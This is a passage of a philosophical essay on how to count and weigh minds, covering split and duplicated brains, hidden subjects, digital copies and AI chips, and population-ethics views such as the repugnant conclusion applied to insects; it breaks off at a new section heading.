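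If dividing a computer's wires in two with insulation turns one mind into two, it is alarmingly easy to double somebody's pain. The insulation adds no copper, and neither half would notice it. Some people conclude that the total amount of experience can't have changed. If so, each half has half the original amount, and the undivided computer had twice as much experience as an otherwise identical one with wires half as thick, so thicker wires would mean more experience. Paul Almond argues similarly that, other things being equal, a mind has more value if the material it runs on has more redundancy.

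Tomasik replies in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that consciousness needn't be conserved as mass and energy are, so one mind can become two without each being half a mind. He also thinks that doubling the thickness of the wires wouldn't matter, because the mind couldn't tell. This second argument is weaker, because a mind can't tell how many copies of it exist either, and yet each copy adds an experience if Duplication is true.

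His better argument compares a computer built from Lego with a tiny one, built atom by atom, that performs the same operations. The Lego computer has enough atoms to make millions of the tiny ones, but that doesn't make it as valuable as millions of them. Likewise, the matter in a universe where one small creature stubs its toe could be rearranged to produce an enormous number of stubbed toes, but nobody thinks this makes the single stubbed toe a catastrophe.

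Wire thickness is only a rough model for brain size, since a human brain isn't a bee's brain with thicker wiring. The closest match to a thicker wire is the repetition of circuits that Chittka and Niven describe in larger brains. If the repeated circuits keep pooling their results, they are like the two halves of a wire before the insulation goes in. They don't add up to a second mind on Bostrom's account, but they might make the one mind count for more on Almond's.

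### Extra parts and fractions of a mind

We could split the computer's components one at a time instead of inserting all the insulation at once. At first this has no effect on experience, because splitting a single component whose halves rejoin before the next one only duplicates a step far too simple to support an experience. As the separate stretches of circuit grow longer, one of them will eventually be large enough to produce an experience by itself, and that part of the experience then exists twice. If the mind is looking at a red wall and hearing a bell, there might be one experience of the wall and two complete experiences of the bell.

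We could also put very thin insulation through the whole computer and gradually thicken it, so that signals cross less and less often. Bostrom thinks this can produce a fraction of the whole experience. His argument uses a single computer built from unreliable parts. If each part gives the right output 99 per cent of the time, a program with a thousand steps would run without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. On that run, every part does what a reliable part would have done, but it is unclear whether the computer has really run the program.

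Bostrom considers whether a computer with unreliable parts has run its program if every part happens to give the right output. If each part has a reliable core that a random device sometimes disables, and the device disabled none of them, he thinks the computer has run the program. If the device disabled some cores and their random outputs happened to be right, the computer has only mimicked the program. The difficult case is a part that has no reliable core and by its basic nature gives the right output only with a certain probability. We could lower that probability in tiny steps until the outputs were pure noise. A perfectly reliable machine runs the program and a noise machine doesn't, and Bostrom finds it implausible that experience disappears at one exact probability in between. Since every part is equally unreliable, he can't say that some pieces of the experience survive while others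 vanish. He concludes that the quantity of the whole experience falls gradually, and that a system could produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

To the person who has it, 0.3 of a pain would feel exactly the same as a whole one. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a pain than when two people do. His view differs from the idea that a lower degree of consciousness dims all of a creature's feelings. It is also compatible with a sharp boundary between feeling and not feeling, because systems above the boundary could still have different quantities of experience.

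But the argument depends on rejecting a sudden cut-off, and someone like Simon, who accepts a sharp boundary as brains gradually develop, has little reason to reject one here. Bostrom also considers that there may be no fact about whether the lucky machine ran the program. In that case, he would treat fractions as a more precise way of talking about minds than our current one.

Fractional minds would also weaken an argument by Chalmers. He imagines a surgeon replacing a man's neurons one by one with silicon chips that do the same job. If the man's experience faded along the way, his bright reds might turn to a tepid pink without his noticing. Chalmers finds this implausible, so he thinks the silicon brain would have the original experiences. Bostrom points out that the quantity of experience could fall while the reds stayed just as bright, leaving nothing for the man to notice. Bostrom doesn't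 claim this would happen, and Chalmers's conclusion may be true for other reasons.

According to Bostrom, a small brain made of reliable parts could have one whole experience, just as a large brain could, so it would be a mistake to infer that a bee has a small fraction of a mind. In his view, differences between animals, like the changes when someone falls asleep, involve what the experience is like, and it isn't obvious that the quantity of experience changes too.

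### A brain made of insects

Tomasik pictures a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, each with about 100,000 neurons, and so counts many sufferers even in an undivided brain. His exponent of 5/6 for a single injury comes from the example of a punch that makes another 100,000 of these parts suffer, since 100,000 is a million raised to the power 5/6.

That figure fits strict proportion just as well, because it is also a tenth of a million. The two rules give different answers only for brains of other sizes. In a brain with 1,000 parts, an injury would make another 316 suffer under the 5/6 rule and 100 under strict proportion. Tomasik discusses a rat whose brain has 1,000 insect-like parts, and says many of them would keep passing information along as usual when the rat was hurt. But he doesn't say how many, so his example doesn't help us choose between the rules.

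His claim that suffering over a lifetime is proportional to brain size also follows from his assumptions. He assumes that a real insect suffers a tenth of the time and that a tenth of the brain's parts suffer at any moment, so a million parts must suffer a million times as much as one insect. But he cares more about a real insect than about a piece of human brain with as many neurons, because the insect is more autonomous and has a wider range of abilities of its own.

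### Split brains

The best-known evidence that one brain can support two minds comes from patients whose surgeons cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's two halves, usually to treat epilepsy. In experiments, the halves can act independently. A patient may name a picture shown to one half while the hand controlled by the other half picks out something different. Bostrom notes that this isn't a case of one experience existing twice, since the halves seem to have different experiences.

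It isn't clear that split-brain patients have two minds. The halves of their brains are still connected through deep structures and cooperate well in daily life. If there are two subjects, each seems to be unaware of the other. Research for Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project gives at most a 10 per cent chance that a split brain contains more than one subject, and at most a 2.5 per cent chance that an octopus has one subject in its central brain and another in each of its eight arms.

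Even if a patient had two minds after surgery, she might have had only one before. The operation could have created the second, as the insulation does in Bostrom's computer. If every human brain had always contained two subjects, that would only double the number of human subjects in a comparison with 89,000 bees.

Tomasik imagines a more complete division, in which a scientist moves half of your brain into another body and rewires both halves so that each can live as a person. He suspects most people would think the two resulting people deserved more concern than the original one, though perhaps not twice as much. If concern scaled with brain size raised to the power 0.4, the two together would get about 1.5 times as much as the original person. The intuition therefore fits weights that rise more slowly than brain size. But it is about the people who exist after the division, and doesn't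 suggest that the undivided brain already contained more than one mind.

### Hidden subjects

In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?* (2022), Dustin Crummett argues that typical adults may well contain other subjects who have morally significant experiences but aren't responsible for some or all of what the person does. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, assess a similar idea, that parts of a brain have experiences which the person reporting on her own experiences can't access. They set out this argument for it:

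1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation.
2. If a part would be conscious in isolation, it is still conscious when it belongs to a larger conscious system.
3. So some parts of a brain are conscious.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block gives the second premise some support. In it, a billion people in China use radios to play the role of neurons and together reproduce the workings of your mind for an hour. If your mental states depend only on how your brain works, the whole system should have them too. The people taking part would stay conscious, so one mind could contain others. Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by adding a rule that conscious systems can't contain other conscious systems, although such rules can look arbitrary.

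If a brain could have *K* conscious parts and the chance that it does is *p*, the expected number of subjects is roughly

p × K + (1 − p) × 1

| Size of each part | Possible parts in a human brain (*K*) | Chance that they are conscious (*p*) | Expected subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million neurons, as in a chicken | about 400 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 17 |
| 10,000 neurons, as in some insects | 8.6 million | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125 | 1,076 |
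| 10,000 neurons | 8.6 million | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 | 68,801 |

The first row multiplies the chances that the two premises are true. The other rows also include the chance that parts as small as 10,000 neurons are conscious. So even someone who thinks the idea is very unlikely could expect a huge number of subjects in each brain.

These figures would reduce the advantage of many small minds without removing it. Suppose every subject counts equally, and the same neurons could form 8.6 million separate insect-like minds, each with a 20 per cent chance of feeling. We would expect 1.72 million subjects. That is 1.72 million times as many as in a brain with one subject, but only 25 times as many as the 68,801 in the last row. If we were certain that the undivided brain already contained 8.6 million subjects, dividing it would not increase the number of subjects.

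Counting hidden subjects doesn't clearly favour people over other animals either. On the assumptions in the last row, a chicken's brain would have about 177 subjects, so a person would have about 389 times as many, roughly the ratio of their neurons. Theories that make it easy for part of a brain to be conscious also make it easy for very small animals to be conscious. Fischer and colleagues mention that 1.5 to 2.5 million mites live on the average human body, and that together they have about 1 per cent as many neurons as the person's brain.

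They give the premises very low probabilities, partly because many theories of consciousness only identify what accompanies experience in people who can report it. If information spreads widely through the brain whenever people say they saw something, it doesn't follow that any small circuit that spreads information has an experience. This seems right, but it makes those theories less useful for showing that bees are conscious, since bees can't report anything.

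Their other main objection is that a mental state depends on its connections to the senses, behaviour and other mental states. A fruit fly's brain evolved to run a whole fly, while each part of a human brain evolved to contribute to a human, so a part with as many neurons as a fly's brain is very unlikely to be organised like one. Some functions that feeling may need, such as selective attention, probably don't occur thousands of times in one brain. Fischer and colleagues think the additional neurons are more likely to provide sharper perception or finer categories. This is a strong objection to counting one subject for every 10,000 neurons, though a few hidden subjects would be harder to rule out.

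Even if a brain contains hidden subjects, we don't know how they fare. Their experiences might be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, or might have nothing to do with what the person feels. If a punch were as likely to please them as to hurt them, they wouldn't affect how bad we should expect it to be. Their ordinary level of welfare would still matter when deciding whether to create the brain, but nobody has any evidence about that. Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on the hypothesis for now, partly because someone could invent equally speculative theories on which small brains matter most.

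### When two minds share a pain

Counting subjects isn't enough if two of them can share a single experience. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have connected brains, which seems to let sensations pass between them. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana has tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. The twins may share a single taste, or one twin's taste may cause a separate, similar one in the other.

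The philosophers Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo ask how to add up welfare if subjects can share experiences. We could count subjects, so that a pain two people share is twice as bad, or count mental states, so that it is bad only once. If you and a friend shared the sensations of one hand and somebody hit it with a hammer, counting the pain once would seem unfair, because two people would be suffering. But some philosophers think that a person consists of many overlapping subjects, such as you with a particular cell and you without it. Hitting a larger person's hand is no worse than hitting a smaller person's, but counting subjects would imply that it is, because a larger person has more cells and so contains more of these subjects.

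Roelofs and Sebo prefer to count states. They explain the hammer case by suggesting that much or all of what makes a pain bad is its effect on the rest of a person's mind. The sensation in the hand is shared, but you and your friend each have your own distress and your own fear of being hit again. With invented numbers, suppose that each person's experience has a total badness of −10:

| | Badness of the shared part | Badness of each person's own part | Total counting states | Total counting subjects |
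|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little overlap | −2 | −8 | −18 | −20 |
| Almost complete overlap | −9 | −1 | −11 | −20 |

The two methods nearly agree when the minds are mostly separate and disagree when they are mostly the same. (Counting states doesn't commit anyone to Unification, because two separate brains in identical pain can still have two pains.)

This solution works less well if a sensation can be terrible by itself. Roelofs and Sebo reply that a person with enough meditative training might feel the same sensation without minding it, which would suggest that the unpleasantness comes from the wider mind. They accept that their view would be hard to defend if neuroscientists found a self-contained part of the brain that produced the unpleasantness.

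Their view also counts against judging how a whole brain fares by adding up the suffering of its parts. If the pleasantness of an experience depends on the structure of the mind that has it, a large mind could be pleased while each of a million small parts was displeased. Large parts would be more likely to match the whole, since it is hard to see how a mind could be happy if both its halves were miserable. So even if Tomasik's insect-sized parts could suffer, we couldn't infer the person's suffering from theirs alone.

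Sebo points out in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* that how many overlapping minds there could be depends partly on which theory of consciousness is true. A theory that only certain kinds of brain can be conscious might rule out many combinations. Integrated information theory goes further, because it says that two minds become one as soon as they are connected enough to share an experience. On that theory, a large mind can't contain smaller ones.

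### Digital copies

People can't yet copy or divide a human mind, but software is easy to copy. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that this could allow vast numbers of digital minds if software can be conscious. If the same mind ran identically on a thousand separate machines, there would be a thousand experiences according to Duplication and one according to Unification. Once the copies received different inputs, their experiences would differ, and there would be a thousand on either view. Whether Zuboff is right therefore affects the count only for exact copies.

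Some digital minds might also merge again after being copied. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* asks what moral interests such a mind would have in its own identity. It also leaves open how much weight to give the number of experiences and how much to give the number of subjects who share them.

Today's language models already raise a counting problem, because the chips that run them often interweave the calculations for many users' conversations. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what would follow if the calculations for one conversation would be conscious when run alone. Many minds could then exist in the same cluster of chips, or the cluster could contain at most one. He considers both positions coherent and doesn't see a clear way to decide between them. For a cluster handling 500 conversations,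 there could be 500 minds on the first position and at most one on the second.

Bostrom's insulation test doesn't settle this either. Changing one user's message would normally leave the replies to other users unchanged, so in that respect the conversations are as independent as the two halves of the divided computer. But they share chips, and a fault in one chip could disrupt many conversations at once. In Bostrom's example, the insulation separates the hardware as well as the programs, so he doesn't have to say which separation makes two minds.

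*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts how many digital minds there could be in the coming decades, counting AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence. Shiller makes one estimate from how widely people might adopt such systems for different uses, and another from trends in the production and efficiency of AI chips. These traits make a system a natural candidate for moral concern, but they don't show that it feels anything. To estimate welfare from the number of systems, we would also need to know how many subjects each system contains, and whether conversations running on the same chips belong to one subject or many.

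## What theories of population and aggregation say about many small minds

At a size exponent of 0.4, 86,000 minds with a million neurons each contain 913 times as much welfare as one mind made from the same neurons. The conclusion that we should create the 86,000 minds also relies on the total view, which many philosophers reject because of what it implies about very large human populations.

### From crowds of people to crowds of insects

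Derek Parfit made the best-known objection to the total view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). For any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if its members had lives "barely worth living" (quoted in Ryberg 2019, *Repugnant Conclusion*). Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

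Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, shows how easy it is to get there. A million people have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, since they are almost as happy and there are twice as many of them. Four million with 999,998 units seem better again. If we keep doubling the population and taking away one unit, everyone eventually has a single unit, yet no step reduced the total and all but the last few nearly doubled it. By then the number of people has about 301,000 digits. (The total view needs far fewer. Slightly more than a trillion people with one unit each already beat the original million.)

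Sebo then replaces the barely happy people with ants. On the total view, creating ants would be better than creating humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total, other things being equal. He calls this the rebugnant conclusion. He assumes that animals with larger brains and longer lives usually have a greater capacity for welfare, so each ant adds little and the ants' total is larger only because there are so many of them. At α = 0.4, 95 flourishing minds of a million neurons each would be enough to exceed the welfare of one flourishing human-sized mind.

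Sebo thinks classical utilitarians should accept this. They hold that pleasure is the only basic good, that more of it in total is better, and that we ought to do whatever produces the most. He considers giving up each of these claims:

- If pleasure isn't the only good, a human's wellbeing and an ant's might not be comparable. But then we couldn't say that the humans were better either.
- If the best population isn't the one with the largest total, the ants might not be better. Most of the theories below take this route.
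- If we aren't required to do what is best, we may create the humans. The world with the ants would still be the better one.

He prefers the conclusion to any of these changes, though he grants that others might not. People are biased towards themselves and their own species, and they are bad at grasping large numbers, so he would expect the conclusion to seem implausible to them even if it were true. That is a reason to trust the intuition against it less, but it isn't evidence that the conclusion is true.

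Sebo is more cautious about acting on it. We know how to give a large animal a good life, but insects typically have huge numbers of young, most of which soon die, and we don't know how to make such lives good. Humans may also have to survive for a long time if anyone is to create happy beings on a large scale. At present, nobody faces a simple choice between a world of people and a world of ants. Sebo finds these points plausible but thinks the first two could weaken as people learn more about small animals and get better at helping them.

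Real policies may still come close to the choice he describes. Warmer climates tend to favour small animals, so climate change might produce a world with more animals and more total welfare, but less welfare on average. This would count in favour of climate change if the small animals' lives were good, and against it if they were bad. Sebo's other example is the distant future, when people might build solar-powered networks of artificial minds. These minds could far outnumber any biological population, so they might outweigh it even if each had less capacity for welfare. Microbes are a more extreme case, since they vastly outnumber insects and each would have very little welfare, if any.

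### One enormous mind

Robert Nozick raised the opposite worry in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a utility monster, a being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that total utility is highest when everyone else sacrifices themselves for it.

Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) dismisses the example, arguing that utilitarianism applied to politics favours small gains for a hundred people at a trillionaire's expense. This is a good answer about money, because an extra thousand dollars means little to somebody who already has plenty, but it doesn't help with a mind that really does feel more. The post also objects that Parfit's cases couldn't arise in a real political community, which is a weaker objection if people might one day design minds.

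Which of the two worries the total view faces depends on the size exponent. For a fixed total size, the view favors many small minds, like Sebo's ants, if the exponent is below 1, and one large mind, like Nozick's utility monster, if it is above 1.

Sebo expects the best future population to contain either many more, much smaller beings or far fewer, much larger ones. He adds that a population like ours seems normal only to us. An enormous mind would see eight billion people as a crowd of barely happy creatures, and a swarm of bees would see each of us as a utility monster.

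### Why it is hard to avoid the conclusion

There is another route to the repugnant conclusion that never mentions totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets it out for people, but it works for minds of different sizes too. With invented numbers:

1. Population A is one large mind with a welfare of 1.
2. A+ is the same mind plus nine small ones with a welfare of 0.1 each. They are happy and harm nobody, so A+ is no worse than A.
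3. B is ten medium-sized minds with a welfare of 0.2 each. B has a higher average than A+ (0.2 rather than 0.19) and is perfectly equal, so B is better than A+.
4. So B is better than A.

Repeating the steps with ever smaller minds leads to a huge population, Z, whose members each have hardly any welfare. Anyone who thinks A is better than Z has to reject one of the steps or deny that we can always rank populations of different sizes. Arrhenius, Ryberg and Tännsjö (2006) report in *The repugnant conclusion*, an earlier version of the same encyclopedia entry, that it has been surprisingly difficult to find a theory that avoids the conclusion without implying something equally hard to accept.

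### Averages and critical levels

The second step fails on the average view, which ranks populations by their average welfare, because adding nine small minds lowers the average from 1 to 0.19. It also fails on the critical-level view if the small minds' welfare is below a set level. On that view, a new life changes the value of the world by its welfare minus that level, so a life below the level makes the world worse even if it is a happy one.

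The table applies both views to the 86,000 minds, with a critical level of 0.02, a fiftieth of the large mind's welfare. Every mind flourishes on its own scale, so each small mind has a welfare of 0.0106 at α = 0.4 and 1 under equality weighting.

| View | Many, α = 0.4 | One, α = 0.4 | Many, equality | One, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 913 | 1 | 86,000 | 1 |
| Average | 0.0106 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
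| Critical level of 0.02 | −807 | 0.98 | 84,280 | 0.98 |

At α = 0.4, both alternatives to the total view rank the one large mind higher. Under equality weighting, the average view ranks the two options equally and the critical-level view ranks the many small minds far higher. So these theories avoid Sebo's conclusion only if each small mind has little welfare. If a flourishing bee is as well off as a flourishing person, then 86,000 flourishing bees have excellent lives, not lives barely worth living, and a theory designed to protect excellent lives gives no reason to object to them. With a critical level of 0.02, the critical-level view ranks the many higher whenever α is below about 0.34, so the ranking changes well before full equality.

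These theories usually compare whole lives, which complicates the comparison because small animals tend to live for less time. Suppose the large mind lives for 80 years, while each small mind lives for one and is then replaced. Over 80 years there would be 6.88 million small lives. Even under equality weighting, each would contain only an eightieth of the welfare in the long life, or 0.0125. The many still score 86,000 on the total view, but the one now ranks higher on the average view, and the many score −51,600 on the critical-level view. If a minute of a bee's pleasure is as good as a minute of a person's, it seems odd that dividing the minutes among more bees should turn a great good into a great harm. Someone who cares about minutes rather than lives will regard this as a flaw in the average and critical-level views.

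Another problem with the average view, which Kitcher notes in *Parfit's Puzzle*, is that it can rank a world with only one or two people above a populous one if those few are slightly better off. The view therefore avoids favoring a large population with low welfare, but it can favor something like a utility monster instead.

It may not even favour the one large mind once we count everyone else. New minds would join a world that already contains many others, and the average view looks at the average for all of them. If *P* minds already exist with an average welfare of *a*, adding *k* minds with a welfare of *u* raises the average by roughly

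k × (u − a) / P

when *k* is small compared with *P*. Apart from the division by *P*, which is the same for both options, this is the critical-level formula with *a* as the level. The 86,000 small minds therefore beat the large one if the existing average is below about 0.0106. That is quite possible if small animals are sentient. On Grilo's figures, soil ants outnumber people by millions to one and have 250,000 neurons each, so at α = 0.4 even a perfectly happy ant would have a welfare of only 0.006. If most small animals have bad lives, the average could be negative. Creating more miserable creatures would then improve the world, provided they were less miserable than the average.

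*Population Ethics*, an online guide, describes variable-value theories, which behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. One version multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population but never passes a ceiling. With a ceiling of 50, the small minds could never score more than 0.53 at α = 0.4, so the large mind, which scores about 1, would rank higher. With a ceiling of 1,000, the small minds would score about 10.6 and rank higher instead. The result changes at a ceiling of about 94, the number of small minds whose combined welfare equals that of one large mind, and it is hard to see what could justify setting the ceiling above or below that number.

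### What a critical level costs

The score of −807 means that creating 86,000 happy insects would be worse than creating nothing. It would also be worse than creating a human-sized mind as miserable as the large mind in the table is happy, because that mind scores −1.02. On these numbers, creating up to 790 such miserable minds would be better than creating the happy insects, which is at least as hard to believe as the conclusion the critical level was meant to avoid.

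A less harsh version gives lives just below the critical level no value instead of negative value. On what Parfit (2016) calls the Neutral Critical View, the existence of people in the critical range, whose lives are worth living but not above the critical level, has no intrinsic value. The 86,000 small minds would then have a total value of 0, and the large mind would still be better, without the comparison to misery.

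Neither version rules out dividing the large mind. Parfit points out that critical-level views still imply a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion, in which huge numbers of lives just above the level outweigh a smaller number of very good ones. He adds that this would be much less repugnant if, as John Broome supposes, the lives just above the level were reasonably good. With a level of 0.02 and α = 0.4, minds as small as an insect's are ruled out, but we still get the highest score by dividing the 86 billion neurons into about 4,900 minds. Each would have 17 million neurons, somewhat more than Grilo's figure for a wild fish, and a thirtieth of the large mind's welfare. Together they would score about 66, compared with 0.98 for the large mind.

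The result also depends on measuring every creature against the same level. At α = 0.4, a mind with a million neurons can't reach 0.02, however well its life goes. If we instead set the level at a fiftieth of each creature's own maximum, a flourishing insect passes easily and the many small minds score 895. A defender of the common level has to explain why an insect's life makes the world worse even when it goes as well as it could for the insect.

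### Goods that no number of small pleasures can match

Another way out is to deny that small pleasures always add up to a great one. *Overpopulation and the quality of life* (Parfit, 1986) suggests that no quantity of barely worthwhile life could make up for losing the best things, such as great art. If an insect can't have any of the best things, then on this view even a trillion happy insects couldn't replace one person who can.

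This also fits many people's reactions to suffering. A commenter on one of Schwitzgebel's blog posts compared the happy insects to the old worry that ten thousand mild headaches could outweigh an hour of torture. Someone who thinks no number of headaches could be as bad as the torture may well think no number of gnats' pleasures could be as good as a human life.

The standard objection uses small steps again. Suppose we shrink a human-sized mind by 1 per cent at a time until it has a million neurons. That takes about 1,130 steps, and at α = 0.4 each step reduces the mind's weight by 0.4 per cent. If at every step enough of the slightly smaller minds can make up for one slightly larger mind, then enough insects can make up for a person. To deny this, we have to say that at some step no number of the smaller minds could make up for a single mind that was 1 per cent larger.

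One reply is that the important losses don't happen evenly. Perhaps a mind loses the ability to plan, or to enjoy music, over a short stretch of the series, so a small reduction in neurons causes a large loss. This would help if those abilities disappeared suddenly, but brains can have more or less of most abilities. The point where the best things in life end could also be vague, like the point where baldness begins. Then there would be no particular step where adding more minds stops making up for their smaller size, which is easier to accept than a precise cut-off. But there would still have to be a region where small differences in size somehow outweighed any difference in number.

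A more moderate view lets us add up goods when they are of roughly similar size but not when one is enormously greater. Many minds of half the size could then outweigh one human-sized mind, and many quarter-sized minds could outweigh those, but no number of insects could outweigh a human. This view doesn't require a point in the series where no number of slightly smaller minds could outweigh the larger ones. However, it means that each population in the series can be better than the one before while the first is better than the last. If all of them are available, there may be no best choice.

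Limits on aggregation also make the utility monster a more serious problem. If no number of insect pleasures can outweigh a human life because human pleasures are so much greater, then a mind whose pleasures were as far above ours could claim the same priority over us. As with the critical level, equality weighting removes the protection that these limits give humans against large numbers of small minds, because a bee's worst pain isn't a small harm if it is as bad as a person's.

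### Views on which nobody needs to exist

All of these theories assume that creating a happy being can make the world better, which is disputed. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody, and a being we never create doesn't miss anything. These views therefore give us reason to make existing creatures happy, but not to create new happy ones. Creating 86,000 happy small minds is then neither better nor worse than creating one happy large one, whatever the size exponent. If we can't rank populations made up of different individuals, the argument from A to Z fails at its first step.

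Most supporters of these views still think it would be wrong to create a being whose life was full of suffering. They need an extra premise to justify this, because if not existing can't be worse for a creature than a happy life, it seems that it can't be better than a miserable one either. One possible answer is that a miserable creature can object to having been created, while nobody can object to not having been created. Critics reply that this treats a being's suffering as a reason not to create it but ignores its happiness, although both belong to someone who will exist only if we act.

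If we accept this asymmetry, creating the small minds looks worse than creating the large one, which reverses the total view's ranking. Suppose every mind we create has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a life as bad as a flourishing life is good. We would expect 86 of the small minds to be miserable, with a combined welfare of −0.91 at α = 0.4. This loss hardly affects the result on the total view, because the happy minds contribute over 900, but on the asymmetric view only the loss counts. For the large mind, the expected suffering is −0.001. The small minds therefore carry 913 times as much expected suffering as the large one, just as they were 913 times as valuable on the total view. Under equality weighting, the ratio would be 86,000. Someone who holds the asymmetric view would prefer to create neither, but would choose the large mind if forced to pick.

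Person-affecting views don't imply that we should ignore creatures that already exist, so they don't settle whether helping billions of existing insects should come before helping people.

### Schwitzgebel's happy gnats

In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), Schwitzgebel takes an example from *Venomous Lumpsucker*, a novel by Ned Beauman. A character breeds gnats, called "yayflies", that can't eat or avoid predators. They spend their few hours of adult life flying towards the horizon in extreme joy. A floating system feeds the larvae on kelp and produces the flies in enormous numbers. Schwitzgebel argues that if classical utilitarianism is true and the flies are as happy as the novel says, producing them would do more good than anything we could realistically do for people.

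He supports this with a calculation. He gives yayflies a 0.1 per cent chance of being sentient and supposes that each sentient one has a millionth of the pleasure in an average human lifetime. He also supposes that a hundred million flies a day cost as much as keeping one person alive for a day, and that the person lives for 100,000 days. The expected value of the flies, in human lifetimes of pleasure, is

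0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000

Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, but his figures multiply to ten thousand.

Schwitzgebel observes that a hundred million flies would weigh 100 kilograms, about as much as a heavy person. This comparison understates the resources the flies would need, because a person's body lasts for decades, while the system would have to produce another 100 kilograms of flies every day. Even if it produced only one kilogram a day, the flies would still be worth 100 human lifetimes.

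His figure for pleasure matters more. A millionth of 100,000 days is 2.4 hours, so he is assuming that a yayfly gets about as much pleasure from its few hours as an average person gets from 2.4 hours of life. Someone who weights strictly by neurons would disagree. A black soldier fly has about 4 millionths as many neurons as a person, so this weighting would reduce the flies' value from 10,000 to 0.04. They would then outweigh the person only if their joy, on their own scale, were more than 25 times the average person's.

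Schwitzgebel invites readers who dislike the conclusion to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. One commenter thought that rejecting utilitarianism wouldn't be enough to avoid the conclusion, because the argument needs only the weaker claims that pleasure is good for whoever feels it and that promoting welfare is important, the more the better. But someone with a person-affecting view can accept that promoting welfare is important and still deny that creating yayflies promotes it. The average and critical-level views also imply that we shouldn't create the flies, unless the existing average or the critical level is almost zero.

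Another character in the novel suggests simulating a single yayfly on a computer and multiplying the intensity of its pleasure by a trillion, four times over. That yayfly would be a utility monster with an insect's mind. It is doubtful that increasing a number in a program would intensify any feeling, but if it did, even a small mind could outweigh everyone else.

### Whether humanity would lose its priority

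In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) ask whether arguments like these would push human interests far down our list of priorities. They combine the claim that our concern for a being should be proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain with the claim that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. There are about 10^19 insects. If all of them had that much, together they would count as much as 10^13 people, over a thousand times the human population.

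The claim about insects doesn't require giving small minds much weight. A bee has about 11 millionths as many neurons as a person, so even someone who weights minds strictly by neuron count would give a bee more than a millionth of a person's weight.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong draw a similar conclusion about AI from a different moral theory. Many philosophers who reject utilitarianism think that a being deserves at least equal rights if it can consciously deliberate as well as a human can. If AI systems soon reach that level, they could be numerous and have interests that conflict with ours. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also find it suspiciously self-serving to claim that our reason, creativity and emotional depth put us above other animals while denying that any being could rank above us.

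Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, one of the books under review, treats several claims as serious possibilities, including that insects matter morally and that all beings that matter have an equal stake in life, so that the best possible elephant life matters no more than the best possible ant life. Sebo doesn't commit himself to the second claim. He said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if an elephant can suffer much more than an ant, it should get priority to that degree. The reviewers test the two claims with a case in which we can save either a human stranger or two ants from a runaway trolley. If both claims are true and the value of lives adds up, it seems we must save the ants.

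The case for saving two ants over a person depends mostly on weighting ants and people equally. If we weight them by neuron count instead and ignore length of life, a person is worth about 164 ants of 250,000 neurons each at α = 0.4 and 344,000 at α = 1. The reviewers' other trolley case, a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants, is harder to dismiss, because even at α = 1 the colony has the weight of 29 people. Length of life could reverse this. If each ant had a year left and the neighbour had 40, the colony would count for less than the neighbour at α = 1.

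Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think all three books stop short of the conclusions their arguments lead to. Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience*, would let panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate. The reviewers expect such panels to protect human interests. They calculate that if insects had a 10 per cent chance of having a millionth of human sentience, a fair panel would have about a hundred members representing insects for every one representing humans. Sebo recommends policies that benefit both humans and other animals, and says we may still meet our own needs. The reviewers ask why his principles would guarantee us that if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours. The third book, Webb Keane's *Animals, Robots, Gods*, describes how cultures relate to animals, gods and machines, and ends by warning against interfering with other ways of life.

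The reviewers agree that if certain common moral principles are correct, humanity deserves much less priority than it now receives. One reviewer is tempted to accept that conclusion, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies it. They don't say who holds which view, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's draft of September 2025 took no position. Schwitzgebel's post on yayflies only invites readers to doubt one moral theory, which is weak evidence that he is the one who would change the principles.

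The second author has the harder task because replacing one principle would not solve his problem. If he rejected equality weighting, two ants would no longer outweigh the stranger, but 10^19 insects could still outweigh humanity under strict size weighting. Giving up the total view would remove the duty to create insects, but it might not settle how much we should do for those already alive. To keep humanity's usual priority in every case, he would probably also need to limit how far small harms add up, or to argue that we owe more to other people because of our relationships with them. Neither change would require him to deny that insects feel.

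## Choosing when both views might be true

Someone might think that bees probably feel very little but still see a one-in-ten chance that they feel as strongly as people do. That person could average over the possibilities, but the average would treat a chance of severe suffering the same as the certainty of proportionally milder suffering. It can also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit.

### A small chance of strong feeling

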